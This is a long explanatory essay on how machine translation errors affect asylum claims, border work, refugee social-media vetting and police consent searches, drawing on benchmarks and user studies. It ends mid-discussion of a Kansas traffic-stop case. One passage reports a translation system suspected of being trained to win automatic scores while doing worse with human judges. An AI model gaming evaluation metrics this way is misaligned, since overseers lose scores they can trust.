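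The independence assumption is wrong because errors cluster. A system that doesn't know the name of a village or a militia will probably get it wrong each time, and a poor microphone affects the whole conversation. Suppose that utterances succeed or fail in blocks of ten, with p still at 0.5 percent. A 400-utterance interview then has 40 independent chances of error instead of 400, and the probability of at least one error falls from 87 to 18 percent. The average number of errors per interview is still two, so interviews with errors contain about eleven each.

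Errors also cluster by speaker. If nine applicants in ten speak a dialect that the app translates perfectly and the tenth speaks one in which it fails 5 percent of the time, the average error rate is again 0.5 percent. About one interview in ten then contains a consequential error, because nearly every interview in the second dialect has at least one. The formula overstates how many interviews are affected when errors cluster, but an agency that relied on the average would also not see which applicants are affected. An officer who asks the same question twice may get the same wrong translation both times and take the agreement as confirmation.

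### How good the best systems are now

The most useful public measurements come from WMT, an annual conference at which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts and people who know both languages judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on texts chosen to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, and in 10 of those it did as well as a professional human translator or better. Human translations were available for 15 of the pairs and reached the top group in only six, though they had not necessarily been checked the way a sworn translation is.

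The results varied widely by language. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for a few pairs. Each language had different annotators, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| From English into | Best system | Human translator |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai (Kenya) | 9.8 | 9.6 |

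Bhojpuri shows that systems don't translate every less-supported language badly. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Gemini scored only 60.6 in Egyptian Arabic, and five of the judged systems scored below 3. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai output largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the human translator scored no better, and the Maasai annotators agreed poorly with one another, so part of that result may reflect the evaluation rather than the translations.

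The 2026 round tested newer models. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, entered their own translations and recalculated the human scores for 16 language pairs from the organisers' released data. Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Human correction of machine output came eighth when they averaged scores by passage and second when they averaged by document. The order is only rough because annotators did not judge every entry on the same passages. By contrast, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that the machine systems in its test beat the human reference on accuracy. It also found that rankings changed with the scoring method.

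The best systems now translate ordinary written text between well-supported languages about as well as a professional translator. Which does better depends on the texts, the translator and the scoring. These systems are far better than the software behind most of the well-known translation failures, and an agency can no longer assume that a tired freelancer will outperform them.

Machine translation is still less accurate on speech than on written text. In 2025 speech was the hardest kind of material overall, probably because the systems had to work from automatic transcripts that contained recognition errors. The best system for Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. In the 2026 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents that came with a video or screenshots. Most of the latter were spoken. Developers have released stronger models since,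 but nothing suggests that the gap has closed.

The tests also omit most of what an asylum office or a court would want to know. Neither year's main test included legal or medical documents. In 2025 the organisers chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. In their additional tests, the best systems still struggled with specialised terms, non-standard language and, in some languages, grammatical gender. None of the language pairs discussed above involves translation into English, so the results don't directly measure how well systems translate an applicant's answer from Dari or Tigrinya. The evidence for the argument's first premise, that machine translation makes consequential errors in official settings, therefore consists of individual cases and reasonable inference from results for speech and less-supported languages. If measured, the rate of such errors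 could turn out lower than critics expect in Spanish and much higher in Tigrinya.

### Why fluent output earns trust

Detecting a mistranslation requires knowing both languages. Two people who need an app to talk can't resolve a doubt about a translation by discussing it, because the discussion would go through the same app. The officer has only indirect signs, such as whether the English reads well and whether the answer fits the question, and a fluent mistranslation can pass both checks.

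People do seem to use fluency as a guide. In a 2018 pilot study, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat found that ungrammatical output lowered people's trust in a translation system more than output with the wrong meaning. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested what people do with faulty translations in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025). They recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington and asked them to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations and had to pick which of two photographs showed the place she described. The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors got awkward English, some got a wrong meaning that didn't affect the choice, and some got a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph.

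In one message the woman wrote "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", meaning that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages on the floor near an elevator. The translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages". The other photograph showed sticky notes with words written on them.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every type. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish didn't reliably notice errors of any type, even in sentences that English speakers had marked as faulty when the researchers prepared the material. Both of these last two groups chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading, and they were no less confident when the translation was bad.

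The middle group matters most for official work because many officers know a little of another language. Visitors with school Spanish could spot bad English, which requires no Spanish, but didn't know enough to catch the errors that mattered. The groups were unequal, with only 63 visitors who knew no Spanish and 36 who knew it well, so the study could have missed a small ability to notice errors among those who knew none. The errors were also partly artificial, and nothing was at stake. An officer handling a real case might try harder, though it's unclear what he could do to find the errors.

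Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who did not know Spanish relied on bad translations mostly because they had no way to assess them, rather than because they thought the translations were right. Participants who had been misled also became less willing to use the tool again. But the researchers told participants after each choice whether it was correct, and a border officer rarely gets that feedback.

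### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the output back into the original language to check whether the meaning changed. An officer types "Do you have your passport with you?", the app translates it into Dari, and he has it translate the Dari back into English. If the result is "Do you have your permit with you?", he knows something may be wrong. The method needs no extra software, and most apps can do it at the press of a button.

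Back-translation can make a good translation look bad if the error occurs when translating back into the original language. English "she" becomes the Persian pronoun that covers both sexes and may come back as "he", although the Persian was fine. More seriously, back-translation can hide an error. Suppose an officer asks "Were there any charges?" and the app uses a word that means fees. "Charges" is also a correct English translation of that word, so the officer gets his own sentence back and has no reason to suspect that he has asked about money.

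Back-translation also lets speakers check only their own words, which matters a great deal in interviews. The officer can use it on his questions, but only the applicant could use it on her answers, by reading or hearing the English version translated back into Dari. An app could offer this, and a careful officer could ask her to confirm each important answer this way. However, it would be slow, require her to read or listen closely under stress, and still miss errors in the English that disappeared when it was translated back.

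In the classic experiment, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew English but no Chinese. They showed the physicians 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and asked whether they would hand each translation to a patient. The set included an unusually large share of bad translations. Bilingual physicians had already rated how accurate and how dangerous each translation in the set was. Every participant first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw a verdict from quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with.

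The researchers weighted each decision by the doctor's confidence, c, on a scale from 1 to 5. A right decision added c/5 to the score and a wrong one subtracted c/5. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation made no significant difference (7.9 to 8.6). But back-translation did better on dangerous errors. For one prescription of two antibiotics, 94 percent of the doctors with back-translations rightly held the translation back, compared with 53 percent of those with quality estimates. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91 and 37 percent.

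Some of that advantage may come from caution. Back-translations often look odd, and a doctor who becomes suspicious of everything will catch more bad translations but also reject more good ones, which fits the flat overall score. Back-translation also didn't always work. Both groups mostly misjudged the translation of a warning against taking certain painkillers, with 31 percent correct using back-translation and 23 percent using quality estimation. Still, extra caution is an advantage where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary call to an interpreter. The doctors had more confidence in quality estimation, even though it had led many of them to accept dangerous translations.

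### Quality estimation

A quality estimation model is usually a neural network trained on translations that people have scored. Given a source sentence and its translation, it predicts the score a person would give. Mehandru and colleagues used a model whose output ran from −1 to 1 and converted it into three labels, the best of which meant that the translation was consistent with the source in meaning. They set the cut-offs using 125 sentences that a bilingual physician had checked. Of nine translations that carried at least a moderate clinical risk, two still got the best label.

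Quality estimation has a major advantage for official work because it can score an applicant's answer as easily as an officer's question, without requiring anything from either person. If it were reliable, an app could warn the officer when to call an interpreter. The models have improved since 2023, but so have the translations they judge, and recent results are discouraging for the decisions that matter.

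Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents, producing up to 26 versions of each, and first chose the best version by combining the scores of two quality estimation models. A language check then flagged 154 of the chosen versions as being in the wrong language. Nine of these flags were false alarms in Indonesian, and the other 145 were correct. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were not, and 51 of those were in Russian. The quality models had scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. A Kazakh speaker would notice this at once, but the score meant to protect people who can't read Kazakh would have wrongly reassured them.

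The team stopped translations in the wrong language from winning by adding a penalty based on automatic language identification, an easy step worth copying. The underlying weakness was harder to fix. When the three quality models they tested picked the better of two translations, they agreed with human judges only 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. One of the models, which highlights suspected errors, marked about nine times as many as a human annotator did and often labeled minor errors major or critical. An officer who saw that many warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

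Systems can also learn to get high automatic scores without translating better. In the 2025 WMT round, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its developers had used such scores to train it. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submitted system instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones. Automatic and human scores still disagreed that year. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that ranked human translation from scratch mid-table, at 13.3 on average, although it came first on the human scores that Kanojia's team recalculated.

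Quality estimation still separates usable translations from broken ones quite well, and an agency can use it over thousands of documents to find where its system performs badly. It is much weaker at determining whether the one sentence on an officer's screen is safe to rely on.

### Checks that ask questions

A newer method tests whether a translation preserves the answers to specific questions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, start from an English source sentence. A language model lists the facts in it and writes questions about them. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output, and software compares the answers. For "Come back on Tuesday with your passport", one question might be "When should the person come back?" If the back-translation has Thursday, the answers differ and the user can see what is wrong. The overall score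 is the average similarity of the N pairs of answers:

score = (1/N) × [similarity of pair 1 + … + similarity of pair N]

They tested the method on biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. With a cut-off on the score, it correctly accepted or rejected the translation in 75.75 percent of cases. A simple automatic comparison of the source with its back-translation did so in 68.85 percent, and established quality estimation models in about 60 to 64 percent. The test was a simulation without human users.

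The answers' average scores on a measure of shared words were close, at 0.736 for translations without real errors and 0.688 for those with critical errors, so any cut-off will misclassify many translations. The method also had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and with added details that the context already implied. Both could matter in an asylum claim, where "he threatened me" and "he seriously threatened me" may lead to different questions. Because the answers come from a back-translation, errors that the back-translation corrects stay hidden here too.

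In a second study, *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested the method with people. They asked 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish to judge 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance. Half were safe to pass on to a neighbour and half needed a bilingual check first. Participants decided once on their own and again with one of four kinds of help.

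| Help | Correct decisions with help | Switched from right to wrong | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Written explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

Every kind of help except the highlights produced a significant improvement. The table of questions did best, but its lead over back-translation was too small to rule out chance. People rated the language model's explanations as highly as the question table, even though the explanations led them to abandon a correct decision more often than any other kind of help. An official who asks a chatbot whether its translation is good may likewise be misled by an explanation they rate highly.

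Even with the best help, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, on a test where guessing would get half the answers right. They were generally better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones, which is the less useful skill when errors are rare and serious. The researchers also chose sentences on which their bilingual annotators largely agreed, so the cases were probably clearer than those in ordinary conversation.

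The checks also take time. The median participant needed 15 minutes for the 20 sentences, or 45 seconds each. At that pace, a 400-utterance interview would take five hours to check, although a practised user would be faster because each sentence involved two decisions. Officials would have to choose which answers to check, and they would see no sign of error in a translation that was fluent but wrong.

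The participants, like the doctors in the earlier experiment, understood the source text but not the translation. An officer asking a question is in the same position, but an officer reading an applicant's answer is more like the museum visitors, who understood only the translation and did worst when they knew no Spanish. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit such readers and that the question table would need redesigning. The best-tested checks therefore apply to the officer's questions, which matter less to the claim than the applicant's answers.

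### Whether better systems make errors harder to spot

The evidence suggests that errors can become harder to notice as machine translation improves, depending on the reader. People with some knowledge of both languages probably do lose a useful cue. The museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed wrong meanings, and newer systems have largely eliminated awkward English. Automation complacency would make such readers even less likely to notice errors.

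An officer who speaks no Dari has less ability to detect errors to begin with. If visitors without Spanish missed even the awkward sentences, the share of errors they noticed was already near zero and could hardly fall. For them, a system that makes half as many consequential errors should leave roughly half as many unnoticed. Better software would then improve safety, probably more than any warning label. But an agency that sees good results may start using the app for interviews where it would once have booked an interpreter, and total errors can then rise even as the error rate falls.

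Automatic checks also seem to become less reliable as translations improve. In Kanojia and colleagues' test, one quality model correlated moderately well with human scores (0.495) on the translations that human judges rated highest, but the other two reached only 0.166 and 0.071. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because correlations always shrink when all the translations being compared are good. They still mean that the software is least informative about the translations an official is most likely to see from a modern system.

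All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would mix consequential errors from a 2020 system and a 2026 system with correct translations, show them to the same readers, and count how many of each system's errors they caught. Nobody appears to have run this test, either with bilingual readers or with officials who know only one of the languages.

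## Asylum claims: when a mistranslation looks like a contradiction

An asylum applicant seldom has documents that prove what happened to her, so the decision depends largely on whether officials believe her. They can rarely investigate events in another country, but they can compare what she said on different occasions. Before the decision, she may have spoken to a border officer, filled in a form, signed a longer statement and answered questions at an interview. If a date or a companion differs between accounts, an official may conclude that she made up the story and forgot part of it.

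US law gives decision-makers a lot of room to reason this way. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, an immigration judge may disbelieve an applicant because her written and oral statements differ, even on a point that doesn't go to the heart of her claim. The judge must consider the circumstances in which she made each statement, which could include a bad translation, but only if the judge knows about it. Under EU law, an applicant doesn't need documents to prove a point if her statements are coherent and plausible and she meets certain other conditions, so a contradiction can lose her the benefit of the doubt.

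Truthful people also contradict themselves. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Jane Herlihy and two colleagues interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, weeks or months apart. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain and had no reason to invent anything, but discrepancies between their two accounts were common, especially in peripheral details.

How much a contradiction should count against an applicant depends on how often truthful people produce one:

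odds of lying afterwards = odds of lying before × P(contradiction | lying) ÷ P(contradiction | truthful)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of false claims contain a serious contradiction and 10 percent of true ones do. An official who starts with even odds and finds a contradiction should then think it 80 percent likely that the applicant is lying. Now suppose that an app translated one of the applicant's two accounts and had a 20 percent chance of creating a contradiction. Then 52 percent of false claims and 28 percent of true ones would contain a contradiction, and the probability that the applicant is lying would fall to 65 percent. An official who doesn't know about the app will still put it at 80 percent.

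The risk is greatest when an asylum applicant's written statement and interview are translated into English in different ways. If the same app translates both, it may make the same mistake twice, and the accounts will match. If an app mistranslates the statement and a competent interpreter handles the interview, the accounts will contradict each other. The official notices the difference but takes it for a lie, so the translation error goes unnoticed.

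### The "I" that became "we"

In the best-known case, a mistranslated pronoun seems to have created the apparent contradiction. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), a Pashto-speaking woman told US officials in her first interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network that helps migrants, reviewed the papers and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

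One possible cause is confusion between Afghanistan's two main languages, Pashto and Dari. When a Pashto speaker describes something she did to someone or something in the past, the word for "I" is *mā*. In Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, a word with the same spelling means "we". A system trained on much more Persian than Pashto might therefore translate the Pashto word as "we". This is only a guess, since nobody has published the original statement.

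Later versions of the story differ. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described the same pronoun change as a recent case in Dari. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* (2023) mentions at least one Afghan refusal in the previous year, which doesn't fit a case from 2020. There may have been two cases, or people may have retold one case inaccurately. A more recent commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still uses the changed pronoun as its example of a refused claim.

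It is also unclear who used the tool. The AI Incident Database lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles many asylum claims, as the alleged user. But its only source is the Rest of World article, which names neither the tool nor the person who ran it. In immigration court, whoever files a document in another language has to attach an English translation and a signed certificate from the translator. The applicant's side therefore normally supplies the translation of a statement supporting a claim, and may well have used the tool. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* attributes an earlier refusal of an Afghan claim to the government's machine translation, but provides no supporting documents.

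### A father, a city and a month

Slang can cause mistranslations even in Spanish, which has far more training text than Pashto. A woman seeking asylum from domestic violence called her abuser "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also slang for "my father". A translation tool translated the phrase literally and her claim failed, according to *The Automation of Deportation* (Browning, 2025), a law review article that draws on a September 2023 Guardian report. Respond Crisis Translation says this was only the initial decision and she later won. Futurism's account of the case omits the later success.

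Neither Browning nor Respond explains exactly why the word mattered. If other parts of her file described violence by her father, a reference to an abusive boss would have seemed to contradict them. The error could also have hurt her claim even if nothing in the file contradicted it. US asylum law protects people who face persecution for particular reasons, such as membership in a social group, and an official may see an employer's violence as an ordinary crime.

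A third case involved errors that anybody could see. Carlos, a pseudonym, fled gang activity in Brazil after his son was murdered. He speaks Portuguese and is illiterate. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, which The Star reprinted in September 2023, reported that he completed his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app during six months in immigration detention in California. According to Browning, the staff trying to help him spoke only English and Spanish, and the tool could not handle his regional dialect. The form gave his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon" and described his son's murder as "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON".

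Even a reader who knew no Portuguese could tell that something had gone wrong, but the form still went to the court. Carlos couldn't read it in any language, and the staff around him may have had nobody to call. Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who later worked with him, thinks the mistakes led officials to reject early attempts to secure his release. He left detention in May 2020, after they had begun working together. The errors may therefore have prolonged his detention, but there is no report that they led to a refusal of asylum.

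The Star's copy of the report gives less detail about two other problems. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond and used to work for Google Translate, said that apps had turned people's names into months. This could easily happen to a man called Julio, which is also Spanish for July, and the name on his form would then not match his passport. Koren gave no specific case or outcome. She also said that a failing app had made lawyers miss a crucial detail in a woman's account of abuse. The outcome of that case is unknown too.

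### When the form may be the only account

Errors in an applicant's own papers now matter more in the United States. USCIS used to offer an interview to everyone who applied to it for asylum. Since July 28, 2026, its officers may send a claim to an immigration judge without an interview if the applicant has no other legal basis to stay and the officer decides from the file that she doesn't qualify (USCIS, 2026). The agency estimates that this could affect up to 444,724 of the 1,434,145 claims it had pending, and about 132,167 new applicants a year. It warns in its revised instructions that the form and the documents filed with it may be an applicant's only opportunity to prove her case.

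An applicant whose translation app had changed "I" to "we" could once have corrected the error at her asylum interview. Now she may first hear of it in court, where a government lawyer can question her about it. The agency's letter explaining the referral no longer has to assess her credibility, so she may not learn from it that her wording raised doubts. But she can still amend her application until the officer decides, and the agency still interviews applicants before it grants or denies asylum. An applicant who isn't interviewed also gives one fewer account that could conflict with the others.

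Errors about dates are a particular risk because applicants generally have to file within a year of arriving. USCIS says it could scan applications electronically for the date of last entry before an officer reviews them. Critics told Context that wrong time frames were among the errors they had seen. An applicant who misunderstood a translated question about her arrival could be treated as a late filer, although the officer might catch the mistake or ask her for more evidence.

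The agency leaves much of the translation to applicants. They must complete the form in English and, if they get an interview, bring their own interpreter. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, asked the agency to drop the interpreter requirement. Someone who can barely pay an interpreter for one day has an obvious reason to use a translation app for the form.

In a June 2023 memo, David Neal, then director of the agency that runs the immigration courts, called services such as Google Translate "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents and sworn statements, and told judges not to recommend them for court filings. *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (Owen, 2025) withdrew the whole memo. Owen, the acting director, objected to its tone as patronising, to its pressure on judges to extend deadlines, and to its instruction that they look into detention centre libraries.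 Owen did not dispute Neal's warning about translation software, and affirmed that the courts would keep providing professional interpreters where appropriate. But those interpreters work at hearings, and Neal's warning was about papers that applicants prepare beforehand.

Machine translation could also make honest applicants look dishonest by making their accounts too similar. USCIS's Asylum Text Analytics tool searches the written accounts in asylum applications for shared wording as a sign of copied stories. Refugees International points out that a common language pattern may come from someone without a lawyer doing their best in a foreign language. Translation software favours likely wording, so it could give two people who fled the same militia nearly the same English sentences. No published case seems to show that this has happened.

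### Conversations with officials

Mistranslations in official conversations could do the same damage, but there is much less evidence about them. FedScoop reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use Google Translate. They also use the agency's own app, CBP Translate, which relies on Google's cloud translation service, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*.

Several accounts seem to confuse CBP Translate with CBP One, an app that people used to start the asylum process at the border. Browning writes that CBP Translate handles only English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, but Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* attributes that limit to CBP One, which the government shut down on January 20, 2025. The reported errors also concern CBP One. A policy director at Respond told PBS News Hour that the app's Haitian Creole text contained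 mistranslations because the agency had relied on machines alone. Futurism mentions a page of frequently asked questions that appeared in Haitian Creole as a string of letters. Such errors in what the agency told applicants could make someone miss a step, but they didn't put false statements in her file.

A mistranslation by CBP Translate could look like a contradiction if the officer wrote down the English version and a judge later compared it with the applicant's testimony. In 2005 the US Commission on International Religious Freedom found that US judges were using border officers' notes this way against applicants, even though the notes looked like transcripts but were often neither verbatim nor reliable. Officers did not yet have translation apps, which would add another source of error. No published report appears to trace an asylum refusal to CBP Translate or to ICE's interview translation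 tool.

This may partly be because officials use professional interpreters where it matters. ICE says its deportation staff can reach interpreters for 135 languages through its contracts, and that they used its professional language line 13 percent more in fiscal 2024 than in the year before. But errors in written statements are much easier to find afterwards, because a translator can compare the applicant's draft with the English. After a spoken exchange at the border, she usually has only the officer's notes and whatever the applicant remembers, so the published cases can't show where mistranslation is more common.

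### Google Translate and refugees' social media

The clearest evidence that officials were told to rely on machine translation is a USCIS manual that ProPublica reported on in 2019. It called free online services "the most efficient approach" to reading refugees' foreign-language social media posts, which they had not written for officials, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid organisation, had obtained the manual through a public records request.

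The manual covered only the spouses and children of people who already had refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3 percent of all refugees admitted that year. ProPublica could not establish whether the agency used the same method for others. The agency carried out 11,740 social media screenings of all kinds in fiscal 2018.

ProPublica asked language professors to try the method on casual tweets. In one Urdu post, the writer said their parents had spanked them a lot and also given them a lot of love. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." A satirical Persian post asked whose child lives in America, a jab at Iranian officials with relatives there, and Google translated it as "When will you taste America?" ProPublica ran only a few tests, seven years ago, and current systems would probably do better on both posts. An officer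 is more likely to notice nonsense like this than a fluent mistranslation containing a threat the writer never made. In 2017 Facebook apologised after its software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

The manual acknowledged that online tools might occasionally fail on dialect or slang, and let each officer decide when to ask for an expert. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to know when a post needs a second look. A draft internal USCIS review of one of the agency's own pilot programmes had found that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and in 2016 another review concluded that two cases with possibly damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker who also knew the region.

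A spokesperson for the agency called the vetting "a common sense measure", and USCIS has said it would not refuse a refugee based on social media information alone. That limits the harm from one mistranslated post, but the post could still lead an officer to doubt the rest of the file. Refugees could ask for a review of a refusal, though advocates said refugees usually learned little about why they had been refused. ProPublica did not identify anyone who lost a case because of a mistranslated post.

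Social media screening has since expanded. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began checking posts for antisemitism when people apply for immigration benefits, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 includes a tool that analyses social media for CBP and passes its findings to an officer for verification. If the officer can't read the language of a post, he has to rely on a translation, and his check can miss errors in it.

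### What the cases prove

To show that a machine translation caused a refusal, someone would need the applicant's original words, the translation, and a decision that relied on the difference between them. They would also need to show that the applicant would probably have won otherwise. Nobody has published all of this for any of the cases above.

| Case | Evidence that the machine affected the outcome | What is missing |
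|---|---|---|
| "I" became "we" | A translator found the changed pronoun, which fits the reported reason for refusal. | The original statement, the decision and the name of the tool |
| "Mi jefe" became "my boss" | The organisation that helped her says the claim failed after this translation. | The official reasons, and who used the tool |
| Carlos's form | His translator thinks the errors kept him in detention. | The official reasons for not releasing him |
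| Names became months | None for any particular applicant | An identifiable case |
| The lawyers' app failed | They ran out of time and missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of abuse. | Whether this changed the result |

The Pashto case is the strongest because the error, the discrepancy and the reported reason for the refusal are consistent with each other. The machine's role is still an allegation, though a credible one. The women in the Pashto and "mi jefe" cases both later succeeded, which is some further evidence that the translations had mattered. But both also had more help the second time, and Respond credits its own translators with the result, so it is not a neutral judge of why they won.

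All five cases come from people at Respond, which provides human translators and opposes using machine translation in this work. The many articles on the subject therefore add little independent evidence. The Taipei Times, Context and The Star, for instance, published versions of the same report. Respond's examples could still be accurate, and its translators are among the few people who would see such errors.

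The figure of 40 percent has the same origin. In The Star's copy of the report, Koren presents it as one translator's estimate of the share of his own Afghan cases in which machine translation had caused problems. But Rest of World had earlier quoted Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, who expected at least 40 percent of decisions to be wrong "if we rely on machines". If both figures came from Yaseen, which seems likely but is not certain, someone may have turned his prediction into an estimate about past cases. Browning repeats only the version about past cases.

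Even an accurate count of one translator's cases would be weak evidence of how common these problems are in Afghan claims generally, because people seek out a crisis translator when something has gone wrong. If machine translation caused problems in 5 percent of all Afghan claims, and applicants with such problems were ten times as likely as others to come to him, they would make up about 34 percent of his cases. The true rate could be far below 40 percent and the problems could still affect many people.

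The companies and agencies have said little that helps settle the matter. A Google spokesperson told Context that the company tested each of its 133 languages to a high standard and that Google Translate was free. Dari was not one of those languages. Google treated it as Persian until adding it separately in 2024, so a good test result for Persian would have been weak evidence that the tool worked well for an Afghan applicant who spoke Dari. OpenAI declined to comment but referred to its policies, which at the time barred using its models for high-risk government decisions on migration and asylum. The Justice Department, ICE and the White House did not respond.

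Some translation providers shared the critics' caution. Sara Haj-Hassan of Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, told Rest of World that relying on machine translation without human review would be irresponsible. Other providers were promoting the technology. The Big Word, a British company with government clients, had emailed the International Refugee Assistance Project to sell a product that includes machine translation. The company did not answer Rest of World's questions.

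No comparable refusal from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published, and cases from outside the United States are also scarce. Browning describes two Canadian decisions, from 2017 and 2018, about couples rather than refugees. One decision-maker thought that a couple's use of translation software showed a language barrier too great for a real marriage, and the other took it as a sign that the applicant had made too little effort to learn English. Both couples lost credibility because officials knew they used the software, not because of a mistranslation. Such decisions give other applicants a reason to keep quiet about using it. In the British case *AA v SOSHD*, a leftover chatbot sentence, rather than a mistranslated fact, revealed the undisclosed translation.

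Better software may partly explain the silence. A current system given a woman's whole statement would have a good chance of correctly translating "mi jefe" as "my father", though an app that translates one spoken sentence at a time has less context. In Europe, interviews with human interpreters reduce the opportunities for this kind of error. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative in London, argues that the ban on returning people to danger already imposes procedural duties on any asylum authority that uses AI to build the factual record, even while the EU postpones its AI rules. To rely on those duties, an applicant would first have to find out that the authority had used AI. Asylum files are usually confidential, and few refused applicants have someone like Mirkhail to reread theirs in both languages.

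## Police work: consent and suspicion through a translation app

Traffic stops in the United States have left a better public record of machine translation than asylum claims have. Many police cars carry cameras, and when officers find drugs, the driver's lawyer often asks a judge to exclude them as evidence. The judge may then watch the video, question the officer and hear from professional interpreters before publishing a ruling. Courts see only some of the stops, though, because a driver who misunderstood the officer and had nothing illegal in the car usually drives away.

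### What counts as consent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant, but they can search a car without one if they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability that it contains evidence of a crime. They can also ask the driver for permission, and if the driver agrees, the search is lawful even without a warrant or any particular grounds for it.

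The prosecution must prove that the driver agreed voluntarily, and the judge considers all the circumstances. Federal judges in Kansas ask whether the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and whether the officer used duress. An officer doesn't have to tell drivers that they may refuse, but a driver who merely submits to the officer's authority has not consented.

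A "yes" to a mistranslated question can fail this test in two ways. The driver may have agreed to something else, such as letting the officer look for her registration papers. Or the app may have turned a request into an announcement, so that her "yes" means only that she heard it. In that case she will probably nod and step aside as a willing driver would, and the officer can't tell the difference by watching her.

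Judges also differ on whether to ask mainly what the driver understood or what a reasonable person would have understood from the officer's words and gestures. A bad translation hurts the prosecution's case less under the second approach, because an officer who points at the trunk can make up for a wrong verb.

### "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

The best-known case began at about three in the morning on September 21, 2017, when Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. According to the federal court's ruling on the search, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (Murguia, 2018), Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud.

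Wolting learned through the translation app that Cruz-Zamora was driving his girlfriend's car to see an uncle. Wolting gave him a warning about the registration, said "Adios", and then asked whether he would answer a few more questions. Cruz-Zamora eventually told him there was $7,700 in the car. Wolting testified that he next typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. He remembered the answer as "yeah, yeah go". He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

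Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb *buscar* means to look for something, but Wolting wanted to look through the car, which would call for a verb such as *registrar* or *revisar*. Translated back into English, the sentence became "Can I find the car". Back-translation can hide an error when a word has two meanings, but here it exposed one, and Wolting would probably have noticed the error if he had tried it on his laptop.

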